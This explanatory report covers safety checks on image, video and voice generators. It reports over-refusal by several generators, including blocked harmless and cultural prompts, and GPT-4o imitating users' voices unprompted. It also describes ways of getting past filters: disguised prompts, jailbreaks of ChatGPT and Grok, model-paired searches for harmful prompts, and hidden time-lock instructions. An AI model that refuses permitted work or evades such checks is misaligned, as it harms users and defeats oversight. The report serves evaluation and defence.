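In thinking mode the prompt check missed more than half, probably because this mode had already turned the openly hostile requests into harmless pictures, and the wording of the remaining requests revealed less. The prompt check was still useful, because checks on words and on pictures evidently fail on mostly different cases. Together, the two checks missed 3.9% in standard mode, close to the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent.

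A filter can also miss disturbing requests because it recognizes fewer phrases than the generator does. The generator learns slang, obscure names and indirect descriptions in many languages from billions of captioned pictures. The filter has to run on every request, so companies usually make it smaller and train it on far fewer examples.

A bigger filter would close some of those gaps, but knowledge alone may not be enough. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) used feet as a harmless stand-in for a forbidden subject and trained several image-generating models to refuse to draw them. The models refused most prompts containing the word "feet" and never refused a safe subject. When the prompt used an unusual phrase for feet instead, only one of the models ever refused. The same models did both the refusing and the drawing, so they had the knowledge they needed, but the training had mostly taught them to refuse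 a word, and a developer who didn't know the unusual phrase could not have tested for it.

Disguised requests still get past the filters of leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, as Kern reported in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (2026).

### Disturbing pictures that nobody described

In June 2026, people found that ChatGPT and Gemini could produce disturbing pictures when asked to restore a photo that was not attached. Gangwar (2026) tried both in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*. ChatGPT at first replied that there was no photo, but it generated unsettling scenes when the upload contained nothing to restore. Gemini generated pictures without any upload. Most were odd but fairly harmless, but one was bad enough that Gangwar's site, Android Authority, would not publish it.

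Such a prompt contains almost no information about what to draw, so the model has to invent nearly the whole picture. It is unclear why the results were so grim. The obvious fix here is to check for a usable photo before starting an edit. When Gangwar questioned it, ChatGPT agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore.

In a worse case reported that month by Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, ChatGPT produced graphic violence and sexualised pictures of invented adults in response to a prompt that specified neither. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries the BBC's report, says that Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard said small changes to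 the prompt still produced such pictures.

Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but BBC journalists did see some of the pictures. Neither Mindgard nor the BBC gave a success rate. This omission matters because Mindgard said in July that the same approach worked on Grok, but Grok repeatedly refused when reporters tried it for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

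Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) notes that OpenAI's documented safeguards include a check on the finished picture. It is harder to excuse that check for letting through visible gore than to excuse a prompt filter for missing an innocent-looking request.

An earlier study, *ART* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), searched systematically for harmless-sounding prompts of this kind by pairing two AI models. One wrote a prompt, and the other looked at the resulting picture and suggested changes to the prompt to bring the next picture closer to a harmful category, such as violence. After 50 rounds, four classifiers checked whether each prompt was safe. The generator then drew five pictures from each prompt they had passed as safe, and six other classifiers judged the pictures.

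Depending on the version of Stable Diffusion, 56% to 63% of all the searched prompts passed as safe but still produced at least one harmful picture out of five. The figure for ordinary photo captions was 6.27%. If each of the five pictures had the same independent chance of being harmful, that chance would be roughly 15% to 18% for the searched prompts and 1.3% for the captions.

The higher figure comes from prompts that a program had steered towards harm, so we can infer little from it about what ordinary users would see. The caption result is closer to everyday use, but it rests on only 16 flagged captions, which the researchers attribute mainly to oversensitive classifiers. They also ran the generators without safety filters. In smaller case studies with DALL-E 3 and Midjourney, which had filters, some harmless-sounding prompts still produced unsafe pictures.

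### A mathematical limit on filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no fast prompt filter can work. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that are quick to lock but take a set amount of computing to open.

In the classic puzzle, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a number N. To open the puzzle, a computer starts with 2 and squares it over and over, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding more computers doesn't help. The maker can take a shortcut because they know the primes.

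With the primes 7 and 11, for example, N is 77, and ten squarings give 16. The maker can instead divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and get the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. A real puzzle uses far larger primes and many more squarings.

In the proof, an attacker then hides a locked instruction inside an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model normally writes text by choosing at random among likely next words. The attacker can instead use the digits of the locked instruction to make those choices. Because the digits look random, the resulting prompt reads like any other. The target model can recover the digits, spend the time needed to open the puzzle, and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

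This result assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to open as cryptographers believe, that there is a large variety of innocent prompts to imitate, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The assumption about speed is realistic, since a company with an equally powerful and trustworthy filter could use that as its model. The least realistic assumption is that the model looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks later.

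The theorem therefore shows that no general recipe can produce a fast filter that works for every model. It does not show that prompt filters for image generators must fail, or how often they do. The more computing a generator uses to interpret a request, the closer it comes to the model in the proof. Stable Diffusion's text encoder does a small, fixed amount of work, while a generator that reasons before drawing can work out much more from an indirect request.

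Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters that holds even when the filter does more computing than the model. The proof assumes that harm is hard to recognise in the output, and they note that filtering is trivial when harm is easy to see. The result therefore leaves plenty of room for checks on gore and nudity, but is less encouraging for harms that a picture doesn't show, such as missing consent.

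They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. That seems too strong as practical advice for generators, since OpenAI's two checks together stopped most of the forbidden pictures in its tests. But their conclusion is a good reason to have a model about as capable as the generator do the judging, and not to rely on the prompt check alone.

### Harmless requests refused

To measure over-refusal, Cheng and colleagues had a language model write harmless prompts that sounded risky, in nine categories from violence to privacy. They kept those that an open-weight model called Chameleon often refused, then gave 1,800 of them to five systems, along with harmful versions:

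| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| DALL-E 3 for developers | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Google's Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |

Systems that were safer on harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But the developer version of DALL-E 3 did better than Imagen and Flux on both harmful and harmless prompts, so part of the over-refusal came from poor filters and did not make the systems safer. In the category of illegal activities, Flux refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and only 58.4% of the harmful ones. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT had the same problem, refusing 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones.

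These rates are much higher than ordinary users would have seen, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to cause trouble. Makers have since replaced most of these systems, but the newer ones vary just as widely. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of requests, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%.

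Nano Banana 2 refused prompts about some groups more often than others. It returned nothing for 44.0% of prompts about race and 29.9% of those about religion, compared with 19.0% of those about professions. It refused a neutral prompt about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people on all three attempts. Google may have wanted to avoid offensive stereotypes, which this test looks for, but Persian users may be unable to get a picture of their own culture as a result.

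Refusals also affect people who work with dark subjects. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Models in the study accepted some refused requests on a second try, and others only after the researchers explained that the content was fictional. A teacher preparing a lesson may well give up after a refusal, while a determined abuser can retry with little effort.

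Businesses that build on a generator can't always predict what it will refuse. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the developer version of GPT Image 2, even on its low moderation setting, rejected requests that ChatGPT always accepted. This is one person's complaint, but it describes the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found with DALL-E 3.

OpenAI published rates of wrongly blocked content for GPT-4o's images and for Sora 2, but not in its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5. Without those rates, outsiders can't tell whether a fall in forbidden pictures came from more accurate blocking or from refusing more requests. Makers should publish the rates of both forbidden pictures and wrongly blocked content. They should also break down refusals by the group of people a request is about, since an average can hide a gap as large as the one in Nano Banana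 2.

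## Checking pictures and video before they are shown

An output filter checks the finished picture, so it doesn't have to predict from the prompt what the generator will produce. But by then the service has already used the computing time to make the picture, and the picture alone doesn't show who asked for it or why.

### Stable Diffusion's first filter

The first public release of Stable Diffusion, in August 2022, included a simple output filter. Its makers published the code without explaining it, so in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) used the code to work out what the filter did.

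The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that gives pictures and texts comparable embeddings, so that a picture ends up close to a text that describes it. The filter held the embeddings of 17 forbidden concepts. For each new picture, it computed an embedding and measured how nearly that pointed in the same direction as each stored one:

similarity = (p · c) / (|p| |c|)

Here p is the picture's embedding and c is the concept's. The dot means multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding the results, and |p| and |c| are their lengths. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's own threshold, the user got a black image.

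The filter can miss forbidden content when harmless scenery fills more of the picture. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but suppose a concept's embedding is just (1, 0) and its threshold is 0.7. A picture at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8, so the filter blocks it. With more scenery, the embedding might move to (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.6 and passes, although the forbidden part is still there. Rando and colleagues found that explicit pictures did get through this way, and suggested checking the parts of a picture separately.

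The makers had stored only the embeddings of the forbidden concepts, not the words. To recover the words, Rando and colleagues computed embeddings for a long list of candidates and found exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The filter did not check for violence or gore, so violent pictures passed. Three further concepts described children, and if a picture was close to one of these, the filter lowered its thresholds for the 17 sexual concepts. This was sensible, but it made only the sexual check stricter and did nothing about a picture of an injured child.

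The filter also blocked harmless pictures inconsistently. It stopped 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none of the same scene with Joe Biden or an unnamed man. CLIP had apparently learned to represent Trump as similar to one of the forbidden concepts.

The developers said they hid the words to spare users explicit language. That is understandable, but it meant that people who built apps on Stable Diffusion had no way of knowing that its safety filter ignored gore.

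### Models that apply a written policy

Newer output filters use vision-language models, which take a picture and text as input and produce text. These models can check a picture against a written policy, much as a language model checks a request.

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained a judge of this kind that returns a verdict, one of nine harm categories and a written reason. Models tend to ignore the policy and apply a default standard of what is unsafe. To counter this, the researchers took pictures that people had labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to permit that kind of content, and changed the label to safe, so that the model could label these pictures correctly only by using the policy.

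On 824 test examples, the larger version of LlavaGuard caught 91.4% of the unsafe pictures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of unsafe pictures caught and safe pictures passed, was 90.8%, so it wrongly flagged about 10% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, caught 56.0% of the unsafe pictures. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught under 1%, but Meta built it for conversations about pictures, not pictures alone. People who reviewed LlavaGuard's verdicts agreed with 88% of them, but they started from the model's answer, which may have made them more likely to agree.

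Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) gives a score instead of a bare verdict. The model answers whether a picture violates a policy, and the program compares the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. Leaving out two tuning constants,

score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. A developer can then set a different threshold for each policy. Google compared it with two rivals on about 500 pictures per policy:

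| Policy | | ShieldGemma 2 | LlavaGuard | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Violations caught | 89.7% | 98.9% | 97.7% |
| | Flags that were right | 87.6% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Dangerous | Violations caught | 91.9% | 89.6% | 99.0% |
| | Flags that were right | 95.6% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| Violence | Violations caught | 90.4% | 100% | 100% |
| | Flags that were right | 80.3% | 39.8% | 40.2% |

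In the violence test, the models compared with ShieldGemma 2 caught every picture that broke the policy because they flagged nearly all the pictures. About a third of the pictures broke the policy, which means GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged roughly 70% of the harmless ones, compared with about 10% for ShieldGemma 2.

LlavaGuard's flags were right 88% of the time on its own developers' test and 40% of the time on Google's violence test. Each model came first on the test its own developers had put together. Google's policy also forbids only "shocking, sensational, or gratuitous" violence, so a judge that applies a stricter standard scores lower on Google's test. ShieldGemma 2's F1 score for sexual content, which combines the two percentages in the table, also fell from 88.6 on Google's own pictures to 64.2 on an outside dataset, even after Google relabelled that dataset to fit its policy. A company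 choosing a judge should therefore test it with the company's own policy, on pictures from the company's own generator.

ShieldGemma 2 is not meant to catch harm from words in a picture, such as a hateful slogan over an innocent photo. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) treats visible text as part of the picture and uses five levels instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains a model first to recognize what unsafe pictures show and then to apply policies, which helped it adapt when policies changed.

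OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT's pictures also reasons about written policies. Test results for Images 2.5 suggest that the company's checks struggle more with wrongdoing than with sexual content. OpenAI reports that, among prompts about wrongdoing, its safeguards blocked 10.2% and another 2.86% produced forbidden pictures that got through. The safeguards therefore missed about 22% of what they should have stopped. The same calculation gives 0.6% for sexual prompts. A likely reason is that nudity is visible, while a picture that helps someone commit fraud may look like an ordinary document.

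### Ten million pictures a day

As with requests, harmful pictures are so rare that most blocks are mistakes. If 0.1% of a service's 10 million daily pictures are harmful, a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block 109,400 pictures a day, of which fewer than 9% are harmful.

The filter in this example is more accurate than LlavaGuard was on its own test. If the filter had LlavaGuard's error rates from that test, fewer than 1% of its blocks would be correct, although everyday pictures are probably easier to judge than the test pictures.

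How many misses a lower threshold prevents in exchange for more false positives depends on how far apart the filter's scores for harmful and harmless pictures lie. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same filter gives these daily results:

| Harmless pictures wrongly blocked | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
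| 5% | 9,900 | 100 | 499,500 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 8,110 | 1,890 | 9,990 | 45% |
| 0.01% | 6,000 | 4,000 | 999 | 86% |

Going from the second row to the first catches 400 more harmful pictures but blocks about 400,000 more harmless ones, or about 1,000 for each extra harmful picture caught. A company might accept that for sexual pictures of real people, but it would be a strange choice for cartoon gore. This is a good reason to score each kind of content separately.

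A second, slower model can reduce the number of harmless pictures blocked. Suppose it examines only the 109,400 pictures that the first filter flagged, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first filter's, the service now blocks 9,025 harmful pictures and 4,995 harmless ones, so 64% of the blocked pictures are harmful. The slower model has to examine only about 1% of all pictures, but it lets through 475 harmful ones that the first filter had caught.

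Users can also keep trying. If each harmful picture has a 5% chance of passing the filter, 14 independent attempts give a 51% chance that at least one will pass. Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one picture will probably catch similar ones. Still, a service should count how many of each account's pictures it blocks and step in after a few.

### Harmless frames, harmful video

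The simplest way to check a video is to run an image judge on its frames and block the clip if any frame fails. *TrajShield* (2026) writes this rule as

R = max S(vₜ)

where vₜ is frame number t, and S is 1 for a forbidden frame and 0 for any other. R is 1 if at least one frame is forbidden. Shuffling the frames leaves R unchanged, so the rule can't detect any harm that depends on their order.

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "temporal risk" for harm that arises from the sequence of frames, and describes three forms of it. An action may be harmful only as a movement. For example, a raised hand and a turned face are innocuous as stills, but in sequence they can show a slap. An object or person may change into something offensive during the clip. Separate elements may also add up over time, as when subtitles spell out a threat one word at a time.

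Video can also injure people physically, because rapid flashing can trigger seizures in viewers with photosensitive epilepsy. If a clip flashes ten times a second and a checker samples one frame a second, every sampled frame comes from the same point in the cycle, and they may all be plain white. A short program that compares the brightness of successive frames can detect the flashing without a language model, and British broadcasters already screen programmes this way.

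Checking every frame of a video is slow. A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames. The smaller LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per picture on one data-centre processor, so checking the whole clip would take 18 seconds, longer than it takes to watch. Checking more frames also makes a false positive more likely. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames would flag 91% of harmless 240-frame clips if its errors were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would be much lower, but still well above 1%.

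Sampling one frame a second reduces the processing time to under a second, but a harmful shot that lasts half a second has only an even chance of being sampled. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a small network to divide the video into events and gives the judge one frame from each, so a short event still gets a frame. The judge then estimates how relevant each patch of each frame is to each rule and drops the least relevant patches. Dropping 90% of the patches lowered performance by less than 1%.

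The soundtrack needs its own check, since a calm scene can come with a threatening speech. Services usually transcribe speech and run a text classifier on the transcript, which leaves out screams, tone and whose voice is speaking. Checking sound and picture separately can also miss content that is harmful only in combination, such as an ordinary-looking official announcing an invented attack. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes a single model that checks text, pictures, video and audio, which could in principle catch more such combinations.

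### How well video judges work

Chen and colleagues collected two million real and AI-made clips in six categories and trained SafeWatch on part of the collection. On AI-made test clips, SafeWatch identified the right violations 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.8% for GPT-4o. It took 3.9 seconds per video, while GPT-4o took 6.3. Among image judges given sampled frames, a large version of LlavaGuard scored 22.9% and Llama Guard 3 scored 26.7%.

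The gap between SafeWatch and GPT-4o is smaller than these figures suggest. The main test required a description and an explanation as well as the right categories. When asked for labels alone, GPT-4o reached 82.2% and SafeWatch 91.4%. On an existing collection of violent videos, SafeWatch scored 93.8%, GPT-4o 92.2% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 94.0%. Training on matching data gave SafeWatch its largest advantage in abuse, misinformation and extremism, where the general models were weak.

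Even SafeWatch scored only 53.3% on AI-made clips of abuse, compared with 71.3% on real ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to the generators of 2024, which depicted complicated behaviour so poorly that the abuse was hard to recognise. Generators have improved greatly since then, which should make such clips easier to recognise but also more harmful if the judge misses them.

### How often video generators produce harmful clips

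T2VSafetyBench was an early attempt to measure the safety of text-to-video generators. It has 4,400 hostile prompts in 12 categories, and more than half of them came from real users. Miao and colleagues took one frame per second from each resulting video and had GPT-4 judge the frames together. In most categories, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human reviewers' scores was above 0.8.

No generator was safest in every category. Stable Video Diffusion did well on sexual content, Gen2 on gore, and Pika on political material. Weaker generators often seemed safer because they couldn't depict what the prompt described, especially when the harm developed over time. Miao and colleagues concluded that risks would rise as the models improved.

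Potter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMDT*, tested seven generators with 780 prompts, some openly harmful and some disguised:

| Generator | Prompts not refused | Harmful videos |
|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight models | 100% | 24–36% |
| Pika | 97% | 40% |
| Luma | 75% | 17% |
| Amazon's Nova Reel | 37% | 10% |

The open-weight models refused no prompts, and Pika, a commercial service, did little better. For six of the seven models, disguised prompts led to fewer harmful videos than undisguised ones, which Potter and colleagues attribute to the models' limited ability, not to safety. The exception, Nova Reel, let through 54% of the disguised prompts but only 19% of the undisguised ones, and its share of harmful videos rose from 8% to 11% when prompts were disguised. This is what one would expect from a capable model that depends on a prompt filter.

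GPT-4o judged ten frames from each video and agreed with people 86% of the time. Its disagreement with people in the other cases makes the difference between 10% and 17% less certain. Ten frames are also a poor basis for judging flashing or movement, which were among the harms the researchers most wanted to measure.

Many services let users animate an uploaded picture, and *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) covers that case with 392 picture-and-prompt pairs. It criticises earlier tests for relying on pictures or prompts that are already harmful, and focuses on what happens as the video plays. A service could likewise test its checks on harmless pictures that become a problem only once they move.

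### Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora 2, released in September 2025, checked a written description of each scene as well as the frames and speech. The description can include that one person hits another, so checking it may catch some harm that single frames don't show. A model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies made the final check. Thresholds were stricter for users who seemed to be under 18 and for videos in the app's public feed.

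To test the checks, OpenAI ran thousands of hostile prompts through a version of the model that complied with all of them, then measured what the safeguards did with the results:

| Content | Harmful videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, no real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual, with a likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
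| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

Self-harm had the fewest misses and the most wrongful blocks, so OpenAI had probably set a low threshold for blocking it. If one video in a thousand broke the rules on gore, only about 3% of gore blocks would be correct at the test's error rates. The real share of correct blocks was probably higher, because the harmless videos in the test also came from attempts to provoke the system.

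The table has no row for temporal risk, and OpenAI measured its own product. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* points out that the company's later account of Sora's safeguards explained the controls, again without an independent assessment of how well they worked.

Within days of the launch, The Guardian reported violent and racist videos in Sora's feed, which was supposed to have the stricter thresholds. In October 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16 of them. An output filter is unlikely to catch such videos, since a fake news report may contain no forbidden image and the filter would have to detect that the story is false.

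Sora also drew criticism for deepfakes of living and dead celebrities, and OpenAI stopped users from making videos with a celebrity's likeness or voice unless the celebrity had expressly agreed. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) says the new guardrails reduced interest in the app. That is plausible, but Sora had gone viral, reaching a million downloads in a week and a half, and interest in many viral apps fades without new rules.

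AP (2026) notes that Sora had alarmed people in Hollywood and elsewhere, but OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for closing the app in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a lot of computing power. OpenAI also dropped video generation from its plans for ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the date when developers would lose access to the model. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported that the company intends to bring Sora back.

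### Veo 3

Google released Veo 3, which generates video with sound, in May 2025. Google said it blocked harmful requests and results and put an invisible watermark in every video. The following month, TIME used Veo 3 to make realistic clips of a crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple and of an election worker shredding ballots. After TIME contacted Google, the company said it would also add a visible watermark.

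A label was a reasonable response, because a filter strict enough to block those clips would also block scenes for a film about a riot. But a label helps only if viewers notice it and nobody crops it out, and it doesn't address content that is offensive whether or not it is real. In July 2025 the watchdog Media Matters found racist videos on TikTok that had millions of views. They were apparently made with Veo 3, and some carried the Veo mark.

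*AssurAI* (2025), a Korean project on the risks of generative AI, tested the older Veo 2 and found it mostly cautious. On a five-point safety scale, 53.3% of videos got one of the top two scores, and extremely unsafe videos were rare. Conversational and explanatory prompts led to riskier videos than single requests did. The evaluation used only one frame per video, so it couldn't measure harm that develops over time. Its findings also don't necessarily apply to Veo 3, which produces sound as well.

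Veo is still available. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* calls that version the company's leading video model, and Google's *Release notes* link to the documentation for both Veo and a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash. According to Blake (2026), in *Gemini Omni Can Now Direct AI Video and Finish in 4K*, version 1.1 of Omni Flash can extend a scene to 40 seconds and lets users set its first and last frames. At 24 frames a second, a 40-second scene has 960 frames. Sampling ten of them, as Potter and colleagues did, would mean checking one frame every four seconds.

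## Guarding voice and music generators

Voice generators need checks beyond text filters, which can catch many of the harmful words in a fake recording but can't detect that a voice is being used without its owner's consent.

### How voice cloning works

A voice-cloning program starts with an encoder. Developers train it on recordings of many people so that two recordings of one person get similar embeddings, even when the words differ, and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones. The embedding therefore captures traits like pitch, accent and hoarseness, but little of what the person said.

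To clone a voice, the program runs this encoder, E, on a short sample and gives the result to the speech model, G, along with a text:

speech = G(text, E(sample))

In one common design, the model works out which sounds the text requires and how long each should last. It then generates a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and another network turns the chart into a sound wave. The embedding steers this process much as a prompt's embedding steers an image generator.

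A voice can be cloned from a very short sample. Speechify, an American text-to-speech company, accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). A clone made for an audiobook can read any other text just as easily, so even after a service confirms the speaker's consent, it still has to check each text or let the speaker limit what the clone may be used to say.

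Some voice generators take speech as input instead of text. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, describes software that repeats a scammer's words in someone else's voice during a live call. A company offering this software has no text to check in advance, and any check on the sound has to finish almost instantly.

### What a transcript leaves out

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*, distinguish who is speaking from what is being said. Either can be the problem:

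| | Voice used with permission | Voice used without permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | An audiobook | A fake call from a relative in trouble |
| Hateful or threatening words | Propaganda in a stock voice | A celebrity who seems to make racist remarks |

A text classifier that reads a transcript can tell the rows of this table apart, but not the columns.

In late January 2023, soon after the start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning tool to the public, 4chan users posted clips in which celebrities' voices seemed to read out racist and violent material. ElevenLabs said it could trace any clip to the account that made it, and it limited cloning to paying customers. A text filter would probably have stopped many of those clips, and it might have stopped a recording that a Maryland school's athletic director reportedly made in 2024, in which the principal seemed to make racist and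 antisemitic remarks. A Florida woman told the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports that she had heard "Gramie, I've been in an accident" in her grandson's voice. But a text filter could not have caught that sentence, because the words themselves are harmless.

Sometimes there are hardly any words to transcribe. Brookman quotes a mother in Minnesota who heard her daughter crying hysterically and making no sense before a supposed officer took over the call.

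A separate classifier can score a recording for sobs, screams or sexual sounds, often by treating the spectrogram as an image. Blocking every sob and scream would be a mistake because films, games and audiobooks need them. The score is more useful when combined with other signals, since a newly cloned voice that sobs and asks for money is far more suspicious than a sob alone.

### Proof of consent

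The most direct way to protect a voice is to have its owner read out a sentence shown by the service. The service records the reading, transcribes it to check the words, and compares the recording's embedding with that of the voice sample to check that both come from the same person. The sentence should change each time, because an impostor is unlikely to have a recording of the victim saying a newly chosen sentence.

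In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* announced a test of how well companies checked consent. The researchers picked six free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio:

| Product | Proof of consent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | A ticked box or similar declaration | Researchers cloned the voice easily |
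| Resemble AI | Live recording for the first clone | Accepted a recording in place of a live speaker, but the clone was poor |
| Descript | A spoken consent statement | Harder to fake, though a clone from another service could pass |

Consumer Reports counted four failures. NBC Miami counted five because it included Resemble AI, but IT Brew (2025) reports that the investigators did not find Resemble AI's clone "compelling". Four of the six companies asked customers only for a name, an email address or both.

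A test of six products with one employee's voice can't show what share of the market is unsafe, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that some companies did not answer the researchers' questions. The Descript result still matters for every maker, because if someone can clone a voice on a careless service and use the clone to pass another company's consent check, that company's safety depends partly on its competitors. The company can run a detector for synthetic speech on the consent recording, but such detectors also have problems.

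Requiring a spoken statement also excludes some people with very good reasons to clone a voice. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may have old recordings but can't read a new sentence aloud. Services need another option for them, such as having staff review documents.

The closest thing to a repeat of the test covers only Speechify. Law students at UCLA prepared it for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, which sent it to regulators in July 2026. By then Speechify was asking users to read a script aloud as well as tick a box, but it did not check that the recording matched the script, so the new step did nothing to prove consent. The testers cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure. They also entered texts based on known scams, including a fake family emergency, and Speechify read all of them aloud in both ready-made and cloned voices.

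The document is a legal complaint, written to make Speechify look bad. Its claim that abusers leave no trail may be overstated. Cloning is officially a paid feature and payments usually leave a trail, although the testers also reported ways around the paywall. The result on consent is more convincing because it is simple. A company that already transcribes speech for its customers could compare a recording with a script at little cost.

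### The fake Biden call

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It urged them to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, admitted arranging the call. A street magician said Kramer had hired him to make the recording, and Brookman reports that they used ElevenLabs.

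The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million. The FCC (2024) based the penalty on apparent violations of the rules against faking a caller's number, so Kramer might have faced a similar fine if he had used a human impressionist. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought, according to WBUR (2024).

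In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reports. He had told the jury he meant the calls as a warning about AI. The company whose tool made the voice received none of these penalties.

The case shows the limits of tracing accounts. ElevenLabs had already put cloning behind a paywall, which may deter pranksters, but a political operative can easily afford the fee. The account record would have led to the magician, not to Kramer, and tracing starts only after someone has heard the recording and complained. Tracing can still help investigators and make a repeat harder, so Consumer Reports was right to recommend that companies collect card details.

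Preventing the call would have required a check on the voice itself. Some services compare each uploaded sample with a list of public figures' voices and reject close matches. ElevenLabs announced such a block for election candidates soon after the Biden call. Long lists cause many false matches, however. Suppose an honest user's voice has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any given entry, independently of the others. A list of 1,000 voices will then wrongly reject this share of honest users:

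1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Reducing that to 1% requires lowering the chance per entry to about 1 in 100,000. The service would have to require a closer match, so it would miss more of the noisy or altered recordings of people on its list.

Lists of blocked voices, like lists of faces, don't protect private people, and the voices faked in family emergency scams are almost never those of famous people. But companies that sell voice cloning have little excuse for leaving presidents off these lists. More than two years after the New Hampshire call, testers at the Consumer Federation of America cloned Biden's voice from a speech and used Speechify to produce the same message.

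A company can avoid voice cloning by offering only voices recorded by consenting actors, but it also needs to check the output. While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI added a classifier that compares the output with the chosen preset voice and ends the conversation if they differ.

### Refusing harmful words

Conventional text-to-speech models voice whatever text they receive, so any refusal has to come from a separate filter. Newer models that handle both language and sound can refuse on their own. Chen and colleagues report that one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini audio model, rejected more than 80% of the sentences in a collection of hateful comments.

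They then tested several ways of disguising hateful text on five commercial systems, using three datasets in two languages. All five had refused most of the hate-speech prompts at first. For each system, at least one kind of disguise produced speech from every prompt.

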